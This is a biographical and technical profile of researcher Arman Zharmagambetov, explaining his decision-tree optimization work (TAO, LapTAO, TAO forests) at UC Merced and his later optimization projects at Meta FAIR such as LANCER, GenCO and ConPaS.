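# Arman Zharmagambetov: from decision tree optimization at UC Merced to AI security research at Meta FAIR

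## Who is Arman Zharmagambetov, and how did he get to Meta?

Arman Zharmagambetov is a machine-learning researcher from Kazakhstan. He received his doctorate from the University of California, Merced, in 2022 for work on decision trees, which make predictions through a series of yes/no tests. In January 2023 he joined Meta's Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) lab, where he worked first on optimization with the help of learned models and then on the security of language models and AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks for a user, for instance on the web).

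On his homepage, Zharmagambetov describes his work as one field, machine learning and optimization, and presents his security projects as a recent application of it. His work on decision trees and his work on AI security involve very different models. Decision trees are among the oldest models in machine learning, with roots in the 1950s, and a person can read a small one from top to bottom. A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, which nobody can read that way. He began his career in mathematics.

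### Almaty

Zharmagambetov studied mathematical and computer modelling at the International Information Technology University in Almaty, Kazakhstan, and received a bachelor's degree in 2015 and a master's in 2017. His master's thesis, according to his CV, was on numerical methods for Fredholm integro-differential equations, in which an unknown function appears both through its derivative and inside an integral. This is classical applied mathematics, where the equation is given and the task is to approximate its solution. He and Dulat Dzhumabaev published a paper on the same kind of equation in 2017.

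In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Manifold Regularization*, Zharmagambetov (2022) recalls that he took his first steps in machine learning in the university's robotics lab. His CV is the only evidence for his jobs in Kazakhstan. It lists him as a machine-learning engineer at Alem Research, a firm in Almaty, from July 2014, a year before his first degree, until February 2017. He built systems that judged whether a news article's tone was favourable or hostile, and others that grouped Kazakh and Russian documents by content. He also wrote several papers during this period. One of them, written with A. A. Pak in 2015, two years before he went to Merced, combined deep learning with decision trees.

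In July 2016 he also started at Kaspi bank, where he worked on predicting which borrowers would default, detecting fraud and recommending products. The two jobs overlapped by about seven months. In 2016–2017 he also taught a graduate introduction to machine learning at the university where he was still a master's student.

### Merced and the problem of training a tree

In August 2017 he moved to Merced, on a fellowship from the university's chancellor, to do a doctorate under Miguel Á. Carreira-Perpiñán, a professor who works at the intersection of optimization and machine learning. The first result he lists from Merced, in 2018, was on compressing neural networks. Decision trees first appear in his list in 2019, and most of the work he lists from then on is about them.

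A decision tree works like a questionnaire in which each answer determines the next question. Suppose a bank wants to decide which card payments to hold for review. The first test, at the root of the tree, might be whether the amount is above $500. Payments above $500 go to a second test, perhaps whether the account is less than a month old, and the rest go to a different one. Each test is a node, and each route ends in a leaf, which gives the prediction. A customer or a regulator can read each route as a rule, such as "if the amount is above $500 and the account is less than a month old, hold the payment."

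In his thesis, Zharmagambetov adds that trees are fast to train and use, and that they can handle categories, such as a country or a type of card, without first turning them into numbers. Their weak point is accuracy. In a comparison of methods that he reproduces from the literature, ordinary trees are rated poor in predictive power and neural networks good.

In the summary of the National Science Foundation (NSF) grant for Carreira-Perpiñán's project, reproduced on Grantome, the applicants attribute much of this to training. They argue that the algorithms in use are about fifty years old and yield trees well short of the best possible. The best tree is hard to find because there are so many possible trees. A tree with three levels of tests has seven nodes. If each node can use any of ten features with any of a hundred cut-off values, it has 1,000 possible tests, and the tree has 1,000⁷,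 or 10²¹, possible versions.

Finding the best tree is a problem of discrete optimization, which means choosing among separate options rather than improving a solution in small continuous steps. In a neural network, one can change each number slightly and measure whether the error falls. In a tree, a slight change usually has no effect. Moving the cut-off from $500 to $501 changes no prediction unless a payment in the data lies between the two, in which case that payment switches to the other branch. An efficient general method is also unlikely to exist. Zharmagambetov notes that finding the optimal tree is NP-hard in most versions of the problem, which means that such a method would also solve a large class of other notoriously hard problems. The same is true of finding a tree guaranteed to be within a fixed factor of the optimum.

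The usual workaround is CART, the standard method from the 1980s. It picks the best first test, splits the data accordingly, and does the same for each part, without revising earlier tests. A poor choice at the root makes everything below it worse, and a small change in the data can produce a completely different tree.

Alternating optimization instead improves one group of unknowns while the others stay fixed, then switches, and repeats. Suppose a village wants to place two school bus stops. It has to decide where the stops go and which child uses which stop, and these decisions are easier to make separately than together. The village can start by putting the stops anywhere and assigning each child to the nearer one. It then keeps those assignments and moves each stop to the place that makes the total walk of its own children shortest. Some children may now live nearer to the other stop,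 so they switch, and the stops move again. No step can lengthen the total walk. The process ends when neither step shortens it, though a different starting position might have led to a better arrangement.

Zharmagambetov's doctorate centred on Tree Alternating Optimization (TAO), an algorithm that takes a decision tree of a given shape and improves the tests at some nodes while keeping the rest fixed. In his thesis, he extended it beyond ordinary prediction to tasks such as learning from data when only some of it is labelled.

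He spent two summers at Amazon, according to his CV. In 2020 he was an applied scientist intern with the supply chain team in Seattle, where he worked on forecasting the flow of goods out of Amazon's facilities. In 2021 he studied sound recognition with a group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that worked on Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. That internship led to a 2022 conference paper with him as first author. He lists it under decision trees, although the tree in its title is a hierarchy of sound categories. He also taught for most of his time at Merced, mainly as an assistant on the algorithms course, and won a university teaching award in 2019.

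The thesis and the CV differ on two details. The thesis title page lists the doctorate as Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, as does Carreira-Perpiñán's list of former students. The CV lists it as "Machine Learning and Optimization", which describes the research better than it describes the degree. The bachelor's degree is cum laude in the thesis but summa cum laude in the CV.

### TAO Trees

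In the autumn of 2021, four members of the Merced group tried to turn the algorithm into a product. They joined the CITRIS Foundry under the name TAO Trees. The Foundry is a six-month incubator that offers inventors from four University of California campuses coaching, mentors and work space in Berkeley. CITRIS's announcement of that season's 11 teams lists the founders of TAO Trees as Carreira-Perpiñán, Magzhan Gabidolla, Yerlan Idelbayev and Zharmagambetov.

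They pitched models that were accurate and could be audited. Carreira-Perpiñán told CITRIS that it is very difficult to see how a neural network reaches a decision, or to question whether it is biased, and that the team's trees could potentially fix this. CITRIS's profile of the adviser, *Miguel Á. Carreira-Perpiñán*, mentions finance, law, government and health as areas where practical applications require an explainable model. All this was a plan, and the announcement mentions no customers or trials of the product.

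The team settled on financial fraud, which Zharmagambetov knew from Kaspi. The source here is again his CV. He led the team through two courses of I-Corps, an NSF program that sends researchers to talk to potential customers before starting a company. They took a regional course at Berkeley in autumn 2021 and the national one in summer 2022, with Amer Kayani as industry mentor. The national course came with a $50,000 NSF award, dated May 2022, for tree-based fraud detection models. Zharmagambetov lists himself as co-principal investigator on the award.

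Nothing in the CV suggests that a company followed, and the three younger founders all joined large firms. Idelbayev, who had finished his doctorate in 2021, went to Amazon and later to Snap, which makes Snapchat. Gabidolla finished in 2025 and also joined Snap. Zharmagambetov gave talks at Google Research and Samsung Research in the second half of 2022, completed his doctorate that December, and started at Meta in January 2023.

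### FAIR and his present position

He joined as a postdoctoral researcher under Yuandong Tian, to work on what he calls AI-guided optimization and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. His first paper on attacks against language models dates from April 2024, when he was still a postdoc. In July 2024 he became a research scientist, and he lists his directions in that post as optimization and the "security and privacy of AI models". The exact dates come from his CV. Carreira-Perpiñán's list confirms the two posts and their order, but the profile on Meta's website is out of date and still lists him as a postdoc.

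Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, co-founded FAIR more than ten years ago. Fortune (2025) described it as the place where Meta had "dabbled in moonshot AI", separate from a main effort that served the company's products. Meta says the laboratory's aim is "advanced machine intelligence", which is meant to speed up future products.

In the summer of 2025, Meta gathered its AI work into a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and then prepared to divide it into four groups. This was the fourth such plan in half a year, according to Huang's *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*. FAIR survived as one of the four groups, and the large language models went to another, TBD Lab, under Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. Wang announced the division in an internal memo, which Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward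 Superintelligence* summarizes from a Bloomberg report. The division reassigned many people but involved no layoffs. It put Zharmagambetov, who studied the weaknesses of language models at FAIR, in a separate group from the one building Meta's own.

In early June 2026, Meta was reported to have laid off 8,000 employees and moved 7,000 others to new AI teams (Chandler, 2026, *Meta Reassigns 7,000 To AI Teams*). These figures are company-wide and come from a minor outlet. Later that month Hale (2026), in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, reported that Dawn Song was Meta's new vice president of AI research. Song specialises in computer security, so her appointment might have favoured work like Zharmagambetov's. But in October Meta parted ways with Virtue AI, the AI security startup that Song co-founded. "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned,"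 a spokesperson told Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*. After that, the June appointment is weak evidence of who directs research at Meta. In late November Wang was still in charge of AI there, and LeCun had left. Imperatrice (2026), in *La superintelligence est en train d’arriver*, calls LeCun Wang's former colleague.

The latest dated evidence of Zharmagambetov's job is Carreira-Perpiñán's list of former students, last changed on 30 May 2026, where he is "currently" a research scientist at FAIR. Carreira-Perpiñán may not have checked every entry that day, but Zharmagambetov's undated homepage gives the same job. He was therefore probably at FAIR until at least spring 2026. The cuts that Chandler reported came at about the same time, and it is not known whether they affected him.

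## How does Tree Alternating Optimization work, and what did he add to it?

Pooya Tavallali of UC Merced and Zharmagambetov's adviser, Carreira-Perpiñán, developed Tree Alternating Optimization (TAO). Their 2018 paper, *Alternating Optimization of Decision Trees, with Application to Learning Sparse Oblique Trees*, showed how to reduce the errors of a finished tree that sorts items into classes. Zharmagambetov extended the method to trees that predict numbers, combined TAO trees into forests, and adapted the method to data with few labels. Carreira-Perpiñán co-authored all of these extensions.

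### Why CART falls short

CART chooses its tests one at a time, but the value of a test depends on the tests that come after it. Suppose a bank's fraudulent payments are all the large ones from new accounts and all the small ones from old accounts, and that the four combinations of size and age are equally common. If CART splits the payments by either amount or account age, half of each group is still fraudulent. Neither test looks useful by itself, so CART may start with an irrelevant one, such as the day of the week, that happens to separate the payments slightly. But testing the amount and then the age would separate the fraudulent payments from the rest perfectly.

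CART also minimizes the wrong quantity. At each node, it looks for the split that leaves the classes least mixed in the two resulting groups. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali object that how mixed the groups are is only indirectly related to how many mistakes the finished tree makes.

Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that finding the best tree is NP-hard. Intuitively, this is also because the tests depend on each other. To judge one candidate for the root, one needs the best tests below it, and the same holds at every level. The problem is NP-hard even when the shape of the tree is given. Zharmagambetov notes in his thesis that exact methods are practical only for small trees, up to about four levels deep. TAO instead improves an existing tree, which may come from CART or have random tests.

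### How TAO improves a tree

TAO tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

E(Θ) = Σₙ L(yₙ, T(xₙ; Θ)) + α Σᵢ φ(θᵢ)

Here xₙ is an example from the data, yₙ is its correct answer, and T(xₙ; Θ) is the tree's prediction. θᵢ is the set of numbers stored at node i, and Θ is the numbers for all nodes. The loss L measures how wrong a prediction is. If the tree predicts classes, L can be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. If it predicts numbers, L is usually the squared difference between the prediction and the correct answer. The second sum penalizes complicated nodes, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

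The penalty matters most for oblique trees, whose tests use a weighted sum of several features. A test on an image might involve hundreds of pixels, too many for a person to interpret. If φ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, many weights become exactly zero and each test uses only a few pixels. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali call the result a sparse oblique tree.

Each example follows a single path through the tree, so two nodes at the same depth receive different examples, and changing one doesn't affect the examples at the other. The same is true of any two nodes when neither is a descendant of the other. TAO can therefore train all the nodes at one depth separately, or at the same time on several processors, while the rest of the tree stays fixed, and then move to the next depth. The 2018 version works from the leaves to the root, and the version in the thesis works from the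 root down. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali tried several orders and found little difference.

When TAO trains a decision node, it keeps everything below that node fixed. For each example that reaches the node, it computes the loss if the example goes left and the loss if it goes right. The correct side is the one with the smaller loss, and the example's weight is the difference between the two losses. Training the node is then an ordinary two-class problem in which the goal is to send as much weight as possible to the correct side. TAO ignores examples with the same loss on both sides.

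Leaves are easier to optimize than decision nodes. For regression, a leaf predicts the average target value of the training examples that reach it, and for classification, it predicts their most common class. A leaf can also hold a small linear model.

A tree with one test and two leaves is enough to show the procedure. The left leaf predicts 3 and the right leaf predicts 6. The data points (x, y) are (3, 5), (1, 2) and (2, 4.5). The initial rule is "go right if x ≥ 1", so all three points go right and the squared errors are 1, 16 and 2.25, for a total of 19.25.

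For the point (3, 5), the error is 4 on the left and 1 on the right, so it should go right, with weight 3. For (1, 2), the error is 1 on the left and 16 on the right, so it should go left, with weight 15. For (2, 4.5), the error is 2.25 on either side, so it does not count. A cut-off of 3 sends both weighted points to the correct side. Each leaf's value then becomes the average of the points that now reach it, and a second round begins.

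| Step | Go right if | Left leaf | Right leaf | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | x ≥ 1 | 3 | 6 | 19.25 |
| Round 1: test | x ≥ 3 | 3 | 6 | 4.25 |
| Round 1: leaves | x ≥ 3 | 3.25 | 5 | 3.125 |
| Round 2: test | x ≥ 2 | 3.25 | 5 | 1.8125 |
| Round 2: leaves | x ≥ 2 | 2 | 4.75 | 0.125 |

In the second round, the point (2, 4.5) does count, because the leaves have changed and its error is now smaller in the right leaf. The final error is the lowest possible for a tree of this shape. CART would have found the same tree immediately, since there is only one test to choose. TAO can do better only when a tree has several tests that depend on one another.

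TAO can also get stuck in a local optimum, where no single step improves the tree although a much better one exists. If the left leaf had started at 100 instead of 3, every point would have had a smaller error on the right. The right leaf would have moved to the average of all three points, about 3.83, and TAO would have stopped with an error of about 5.17. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali give no guarantee of how close TAO comes to the best tree.

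If a node's test uses one feature, TAO can try every feature and cut-off and keep the best pair. For an oblique test, the problem is NP-hard even at a single node, so TAO approximates the solution by minimizing a surrogate, an easier function that stands in for the number of mistakes. Standard software can do this quickly. An exact step can never make the tree worse, but a surrogate step could, so a program has to reject any step that raises the true error to keep that guarantee.

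Finally, TAO cannot add nodes. The user chooses the tree's shape in advance, and the tree can only shrink, which happens when a branch no longer receives any examples. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali therefore recommend starting with a tree that is too large. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images (60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing), they started with an oblique CART tree that had 410 tests and misclassified 11.03% of the test images. TAO reduced the tree to 230 tests and the error to 5.66%.

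### The reviewers' objections

NIPS published the four reviews of *Alternating optimization of decision trees, with application to learning sparse oblique trees* (2018). The reviewers were favourable overall, but several criticized the lack of theory. One called the method heuristic and asked for more experiments, particularly comparisons with fast methods that are not decision trees. Another objected that the paper lacked comparisons between TAO and other methods, and that TAO's performance "highly depends on the initial tree structure".

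Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali added a comparison with three methods that classify an item by looking up similar items. The TAO tree made more mistakes on three of the five datasets and fewer on two, and it was the fastest on all five. The first reviewer raised the paper's rating but still wanted a new paper with more experiments.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Old and New Decision Tree Algorithms* (2020), Zharmagambetov, Hada and colleagues compared TAO with six other tree algorithms on 20 classification and seven regression datasets, though they didn't run every algorithm on every dataset. With single-feature splits, TAO had the best test accuracy on 15 of 19 classification datasets. With oblique splits, it was best on 14 of 20.

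The MNIST results suggest that TAO helps most with oblique tests, which are much more powerful than single-feature tests but need an algorithm that can train them. With single-feature tests, TAO classified 88.52% of the digits correctly, barely more than CART's 88.05%. With oblique tests, TAO reached 94.74%, while OC1, an older algorithm that grows oblique trees greedily, reached only 74.34%, and its results varied widely between runs.

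In the same experiment, the initial tree seemed to have little effect on accuracy. The oblique TAO trees started from random tests, but their accuracy on MNIST varied by only about 0.1 percentage points over ten runs. However, TAO with single-feature tests took 1,300 to 1,500 seconds to train on MNIST, compared with 200 to 400 for CART.

The comparison is not independent, since the group that developed TAO ran it. For two of the rival algorithms, Zharmagambetov and colleagues copied the published results because they could not obtain the code. The comparison also includes only decision trees, so it does not answer the first reviewer's question about other kinds of model.

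### From trees to forests

A forest combines the predictions of many trees and is usually much more accurate than any one of them. Popular methods such as random forests and XGBoost build their trees greedily, much as CART does. Zharmagambetov's first major result at Merced came from replacing these greedy trees with TAO trees.

For this he needed TAO to predict numbers as well as classes. In the original version, a wrong turn at a node either causes a mistake or does not, so every example for which the turn matters counts equally. With numbers, a wrong turn can increase the error by a little or a lot, as in the example above, so the weights become essential. In *Smaller, more accurate regression forests using tree alternating optimization*, Zharmagambetov and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020) made this extension and trained forests of oblique trees by bagging, in which each tree learns separately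 from its own random sample of the data. They reported higher accuracy than random forests and XGBoost-style boosting across a wide range of datasets, usually with fewer and shallower trees. In a companion paper on classification, *Ensembles of Bagged TAO Trees Consistently Improve over Random Forests*, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2020) reported the same for every dataset they tried.

The thesis brings these results together. Zharmagambetov trained each tree on a random 90% of the training data, starting from random tests, and averaged the results of five runs. He tuned the competing methods too. These are his figures for MNIST as of 2022:

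| Model | Trees | Test error | Stored numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 1 | 12.11% | 5,957 |
| TAO, linear leaves | 1 | 5.07% | 16,000 |
| Random forest | 1,000 | 2.84% | 10 million |
| XGBoost | 10,000 | 2.17% | 540,000 |
| TAO, linear leaves | 30 | 2.02% | 475,000 |

The single tree is the most impressive entry, with less than half of CART's error. The TAO forest's lead over the other forests is small. A refined random forest with 100 trees, whose result Zharmagambetov took from other researchers, had an error of 2.05%, essentially the same as the TAO forest's. Besides better training, the TAO forest had the advantages of oblique tests and a linear model in each leaf. With constant predictions in the leaves, 40 TAO trees had an error of 2.31%, worse than XGBoost.

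On the regression datasets, the size of the gain varied widely. In predicting where in the body a CT image was taken, 30 TAO trees had an error of 0.58, against 0.97 for a random forest and 1.18 for XGBoost. In predicting the year of a song, their error was 8.83, against 9.01 for XGBoost. TAO forests with linear leaves had the lowest error on all eight datasets in the thesis.

Bagging still trains each tree independently of the others. *Towards Better Decision Forests* (Carreira-Perpiñán, Gabidolla and Zharmagambetov, 2023), published after Zharmagambetov had left for Meta, applied alternating optimization to the whole forest. The algorithm improves one tree at a time, keeping the others fixed, to reduce the forest's overall error. It was so effective that the forests easily overfitted, learning accidental details of the training data, but averaging corrected this.

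### Learning from few labels

So far every example has come with a correct answer, or label, but in practice labels are often scarce. A bank may have records of a million payments but have investigated only a few thousand of them. The main new algorithm in the thesis, LapTAO, trains a tree on labeled and unlabeled examples together. Zharmagambetov and Carreira-Perpiñán presented it in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

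LapTAO assumes that similar examples should get similar predictions. If the first l of N examples have labels, it minimizes

E(Θ) = Σₙ₌₁ˡ (T(xₙ; Θ) − yₙ)² + α φ(Θ) + γ Σₙ,ₘ₌₁ᴺ wₙₘ (T(xₙ; Θ) − T(xₘ; Θ))²

The first two terms are the error on the labelled examples and the penalty for complexity. The third covers all pairs of examples, labelled or not. The weight wₙₘ is large when two examples are similar, so the penalty is larger if the tree gives them different predictions. γ controls the strength of this third term.

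TAO cannot minimize this directly because it relies on training separate branches independently, and here a payment in one branch may be linked to a similar payment in another. Zharmagambetov gave every example an estimated label zₙ and required the estimates and the tree's predictions to agree in the end. This splits the problem into two easier ones.

In the first step the tree stays fixed and LapTAO updates the estimates. They should be close to the known labels, to the estimates for similar examples, and to the tree's current predictions. All these terms are squares, so the best estimates are the solution of a linear system:

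(J + μI + γL) z = Jy + μt + ½λ

The matrix J picks out the labelled examples, I is the identity matrix, L encodes the similarities, and t contains the tree's predictions. The number μ sets how strongly the estimates must agree with the tree, and λ corrects for past disagreement. Each example is linked to only a few neighbours, so most of the system's entries are zero and a computer can solve it quickly even for a million examples.

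In the second step, the estimates stay fixed, and TAO fits a tree to them as if they were real labels, with a small correction from λ. LapTAO then raises μ and repeats both steps, about 20 times in the experiments. TAO suits this repetition because it can continue from the previous tree, whereas CART would have to start again each time.

In a small demonstration with six labelled points, an oblique tree trained on those points alone had an error of 23.46%. LapTAO, which also used the unlabelled points, had an error of 8.78%, and a tree trained with every label had an error of 4.5%. In the main result, on MNIST, LapTAO used 20% of the labels and matched the error of about 5% for an oblique tree trained with all of them. It also did better than self-training, in which a model adds its own most confident predictions to the training data.

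The closest competitor was a Laplacian support vector machine (SVM), which uses the same similarity term with a different model. On a set of clothing images, LapTAO did better when 3% or fewer of the images had labels, while the SVM did slightly better with more labels. Training LapTAO on MNIST took about three hours on an ordinary PC. The thesis does not prove that LapTAO converges, because the usual theorems assume smooth functions and a tree's predictions jump from one value to another.

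Zharmagambetov also used the same two-step scheme to draw maps in which similar documents or patients lie close together. Methods such as t-SNE produce these maps but give no rule for placing a new item. He trained the map and a tree together, so that the tree supplied a readable rule. On a collection of newsgroup posts, training them together distorted the map less than fitting a tree to it afterwards.

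### Other uses, and TAO today

Zharmagambetov, Gabidolla and Carreira-Perpiñán developed softmax trees for problems with thousands of classes. Each leaf chooses among a small subset of those classes. On a task with 105,000 website categories, the best softmax tree had an error of 81.84% and took about 10 milliseconds per page, compared with 89.22% and 1,318 milliseconds for a standard linear method.

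He also co-authored papers in 2021 and 2024, with Suryabhan Singh Hada as first author, that used TAO trees to interpret neural networks. The researchers trained sparse oblique trees on a network's internal features to understand and manipulate those features.

Researchers at UC Merced are still developing TAO. In 2025 Kuat Gazizov and Carreira-Perpiñán published a faster way to train regression trees with linear leaves, the type that had worked best in Zharmagambetov's forests. UC Merced also hosts a list of papers and software that includes a Python implementation of TAO dated 22 July 2026.

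He appears on the list as late as 2026, as a co-author of a paper with Idelbayev as first author on using forests of sparse oblique trees to make neural networks faster. The paper was accepted for the International Conference on Pattern Recognition (ICPR). His thesis already lists it, under the same title, as an unpublished manuscript from 2021, so it does not mean that he has gone back to decision trees.

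## What did he work on when he joined Meta?

As a postdoc under Yuandong Tian, Zharmagambetov worked on decisions that depend on unknown quantities. For example, a delivery company has to choose its routes before it knows the day's traffic. It can train a model to predict travel times and pass the predictions to a solver, a program that finds the best plan for given numbers. The company judges the result by how long the chosen routes actually take, not by how accurate the predictions were.

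In the usual two-stage approach, the company first trains the model to be as accurate as possible, then uses the solver. But a more accurate prediction can lead to a worse choice. Suppose there are two routes, and today route A will take 30 minutes and route B will take 35.

| | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Average error | Chosen route | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 33 | 32 | 3 | B | 35 |
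| Model 2 | 50 | 60 | 22.5 | A | 30 |

Model 1 is far more accurate, but its small errors reverse the order of the routes, so the driver takes one that is five minutes slower. Researchers call this loss the regret, which is how much worse the chosen plan turns out than the best one. Perfect predictions would lead to no regret, but every real model makes errors, so it helps to train the model to avoid those that change the decision.

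### How LANCER works

Zharmagambetov, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Landscape Surrogate*, proposed a way to do this, which they called LANCER. Zharmagambetov is the first of the paper's six authors, and he presented it at NeurIPS in his first year at Meta. The goal is to minimize

Σᵢ f(g(c_θ(yᵢ)); zᵢ)

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For each past day i, yᵢ is what the company knew that morning, such as the weather. The predictor c_θ turns this into predicted travel times, and θ is the set of numbers that training adjusts. The solver g picks the best plan for those predictions. The function f measures how long that plan takes under the true travel times zᵢ, which the company knows by the evening.

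A neural network normally learns from gradients, which show how the result would change if each adjustable number changed slightly. Here the gradient is almost always zero. If Model 1 lowers its prediction for route A from 33 to 32.9 minutes, the solver still picks B and the trip still takes 35 minutes. Once the prediction falls below 32, the solver switches to A and the trip takes 30 minutes. Until then, the gradient stays at zero even though lowering the prediction is the right direction. The cut-offs in a decision tree pose the same problem.

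Other researchers had found ways to approximate a useful gradient, but most of these methods run the solver at every training update, and each run can take minutes or hours on a hard problem. Some smooth problems have an exact gradient, but computing it takes a lot of computation when the problem is large.

LANCER instead trains a second neural network, M, to imitate the solver and the objective together. This is the "landscape surrogate" of the title. It takes the predicted and the true travel times and estimates how long the resulting plan will take. Because M is smooth, a small change in a prediction slightly changes the estimate, which gives the predictor a direction to follow. Training then alternates between two steps:

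1. LANCER keeps the predictor fixed, runs it and the solver on the training days, and records the actual cost of each plan. For Model 1 above, the record would be the predictions (33, 32), the true times (30, 35) and the cost 35. It then trains M to reproduce the recorded costs.
2. LANCER keeps M fixed and adjusts the predictor to lower the costs that M estimates. This step does not use the solver at all.

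The steps have to repeat because M is reliable only for predictions similar to those in its training data. When the predictor changes, the next round collects records for its new predictions. LANCER also keeps the old records, so M trains on more data each round. Zharmagambetov had used a similar approach in LapTAO, which alternated between updating a tree and updating a set of estimated labels.

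For problems like the delivery routes, the predictor is first trained for accuracy in the usual way. An optional penalty then keeps its predictions close to the true values. Without the penalty, it could predict times such as 50 and 60 minutes, which lead to the right route but are useless for telling a customer when a parcel will arrive.

### How well it worked

The first two tests used artificial data, with 1,000 problems for training and 1,000 for testing. One was to find the shortest route across a 5×5 grid. The other was a knapsack problem, in which the solver picks the most valuable set from 100 items without exceeding five limits. LANCER had the lowest regret on both, with a clearer lead on the knapsack. Its strongest rival was SPO+, a method designed for problems in which the quantity being optimized is a simple sum. None of the rival methods beat the two-stage approach on both tasks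 when started from random settings.

The third test used real share prices. The predictor estimated the returns of 50 stocks, and the solver chose a portfolio that balanced return against risk. The scores below run from 0 for the best possible portfolio to 1 for a random one.

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Two-stage | 0.57 |
| LODLs (a separate surrogate for every training problem) | 0.55 |
| LANCER | 0.53 |
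| MDFL (exact gradients) | 0.52 |

The gain over the two-stage approach is real but small, and the uncertainty on most of these scores is about 0.02. MDFL did slightly better because this problem is smooth and has useful gradients. Bistra Dilkina, who co-wrote the LANCER paper, had helped develop MDFL.

The savings in solver calls are larger. On the grid task, LANCER made ten rounds over the 1,000 training problems, or about 10,000 calls. SPO+ made 25 passes over the same problems with one or two calls each, or 25,000 to 50,000 calls. LODLs sampled 1,000 points for each problem, or a million in all.

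Zharmagambetov and colleagues also used LANCER on problems where all the numbers are known but the objective is too complicated for a fast solver. One example is finding the route that gives a driver the best chance of arriving before a deadline when the time on each road varies. Ordinary route-finding doesn't apply because this chance is not a sum over the roads. An earlier method, SurCo, searches for artificial road lengths that make the shortest route one with a good chance of arriving on time. LANCER can do the same search with its surrogate. On a 15×15 grid, the general-purpose solver SCIP did not finish within 30 minutes. LANCER took about a minute, and its routes were slightly better than SurCo's in almost every case.

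A surrogate trained on 200 such problems could then help solve new ones without calling the solver during the search. The time per problem fell from 61.1 to 2.9 seconds, and the average chance of arriving on time stayed at 0.556 with a loose deadline. This is an example of amortized optimization, in which a model learns from a family of problems so that new ones don't have to be solved from scratch. The 2.9 seconds do not include training on the first 200 problems, so the approach saves time only for someone with many similar problems to solve.

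LANCER's biggest improvement came on a harder version of the portfolio problem, with 100 stocks, at most ten in the portfolio and a more complex measure of risk. SCIP had not found the best answer after an hour. When LANCER worked on each problem separately, it found better portfolios than every other method. A faster version, which predicted the artificial costs directly, did only slightly better than a method that ignored the complicated parts of the objective.

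Zharmagambetov and colleagues say the method's main drawback is that someone has to design and tune the second network. They also concede that the solver is still the bottleneck in training. The paper offers no guarantee that the alternation will find the best predictor, and most of its test problems are small and artificial.

### Generating designs that obey rules

*GenCO* (Ferber, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2023) uses a solver to help generate things such as video game levels. An ordinary image generator can learn what a level looks like, but it may draw one in which the player cannot reach the exit. The earlier remedy was to generate a rough level and then have a solver change it into the most similar playable one. *GenCO* made the solver part of training. Zharmagambetov is the second of five authors on the paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML)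 in 2024.

GenCO's generator turns random noise into a set of numbers c, and the solver finds the valid design that fits c best. Training then minimizes

L(X) + γ Σⱼ D(xⱼ)

where X is the set of generated designs. L measures how much the set differs from real examples, D measures how badly each design xⱼ does its job, and γ sets the balance between them. In its main form, GenCO evaluates only designs that have already passed through the solver, so the generator gets no credit for an attractive design that breaks the rules. Unlike LANCER, it relies on approximate gradients through the solver, which other researchers had developed.

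One test was to generate levels for a game based on *Zelda* from 50 human-made examples. Of 1,000 levels from GenCO, 995 were distinct, compared with 520 from the earlier method. Both methods produced only playable levels. The earlier generator had learned to draw rough levels that differed only slightly, and the solver often turned them into the same playable level. GenCO's training penalized this repetition. But GenCO's levels came close to only 82% of the real ones, compared with 94% for the earlier method. Ferber and colleagues argue that this measure is misleading here because levels are mostly empty floor, so a completely empty one counts as similar to many real ones.

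The clearest result was on photonic devices, tiny structures that steer light of different wavelengths to different places and can be manufactured only in certain shapes. GenCO generated 1,000 devices that were all distinct, could all be manufactured and all steered the light as specified. With the method that repairs designs after generating them, only 30.6% were distinct, and they performed poorly. GenCO needed to train for both performance and similarity to known devices. Training for performance alone produced devices that worked, but fewer than half were distinct. Training only for similarity produced varied designs that did not work well.

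In a third test, GenCO had to draw maps in the style of the game *Warcraft* with an easy route from one corner to the other. At a moderate γ, it reduced the route's average difficulty score from 36.45 to 23.99 and still drew varied maps. At the highest γ, it drew blank maps, on which the route's score was zero.

GenCO can guarantee only rules that someone has written in mathematical form. For example, Ferber and colleagues say it is hard to express in terms of pixels that a hand in a picture should have exactly five fingers. The same limit applies to fairness and privacy.

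### Faster answers to integer programs

The third project aimed to speed up the solver. In a mixed integer program, some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For example, a company choosing where to open warehouses can't open half of one. In *Contrastive Predict-and-Search for Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, Huang, Ferber and colleagues (2024) trained a model to guess some of these values. The solver then fixes the guessed values and solves for the rest, which is a much smaller problem. The model learns by comparing good solutions with bad or impossible ones. The method, ConPaS, found better solutions than other learning-based methods and found them faster. A wrong guess can still rule out the best solution, because the solver doesn't revisit the values it has fixed.

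Zharmagambetov is the third of five authors, and the paper's central idea predates his involvement. Huang, Ferber and colleagues (2023), in *Searching Large Neighborhoods for Integer Linear Programs with Contrastive Learning*, had already used contrastive learning to decide which part of a solution to improve next. That paper came out in February 2023, a month after he joined Meta, and he is not an author.

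Other researchers have since improved on the 2024 results. *CoCo-MILP* (2025), which cites ConPaS, describes a method that also models how variables compete within a constraint, and reports better results than other learning-based approaches. *SHSP* (August 2026) and *Reformulation-Contrastive Learning for Mixed Integer Programs* (October 2026) also cite ConPaS.

### The collaborators

Much of this work built on what his co-authors had done before he arrived. Aaron Ferber, Taoan Huang and Bistra Dilkina, all then at the University of Southern California, specialized in combinatorial optimization, a branch of discrete optimization. They had published SurCo with Tian and others in 2022, and Ferber and Dilkina had also published a 2020 paper on training neural networks through integer programs. The three of them and Tian co-authored LANCER, GenCO and ConPaS.

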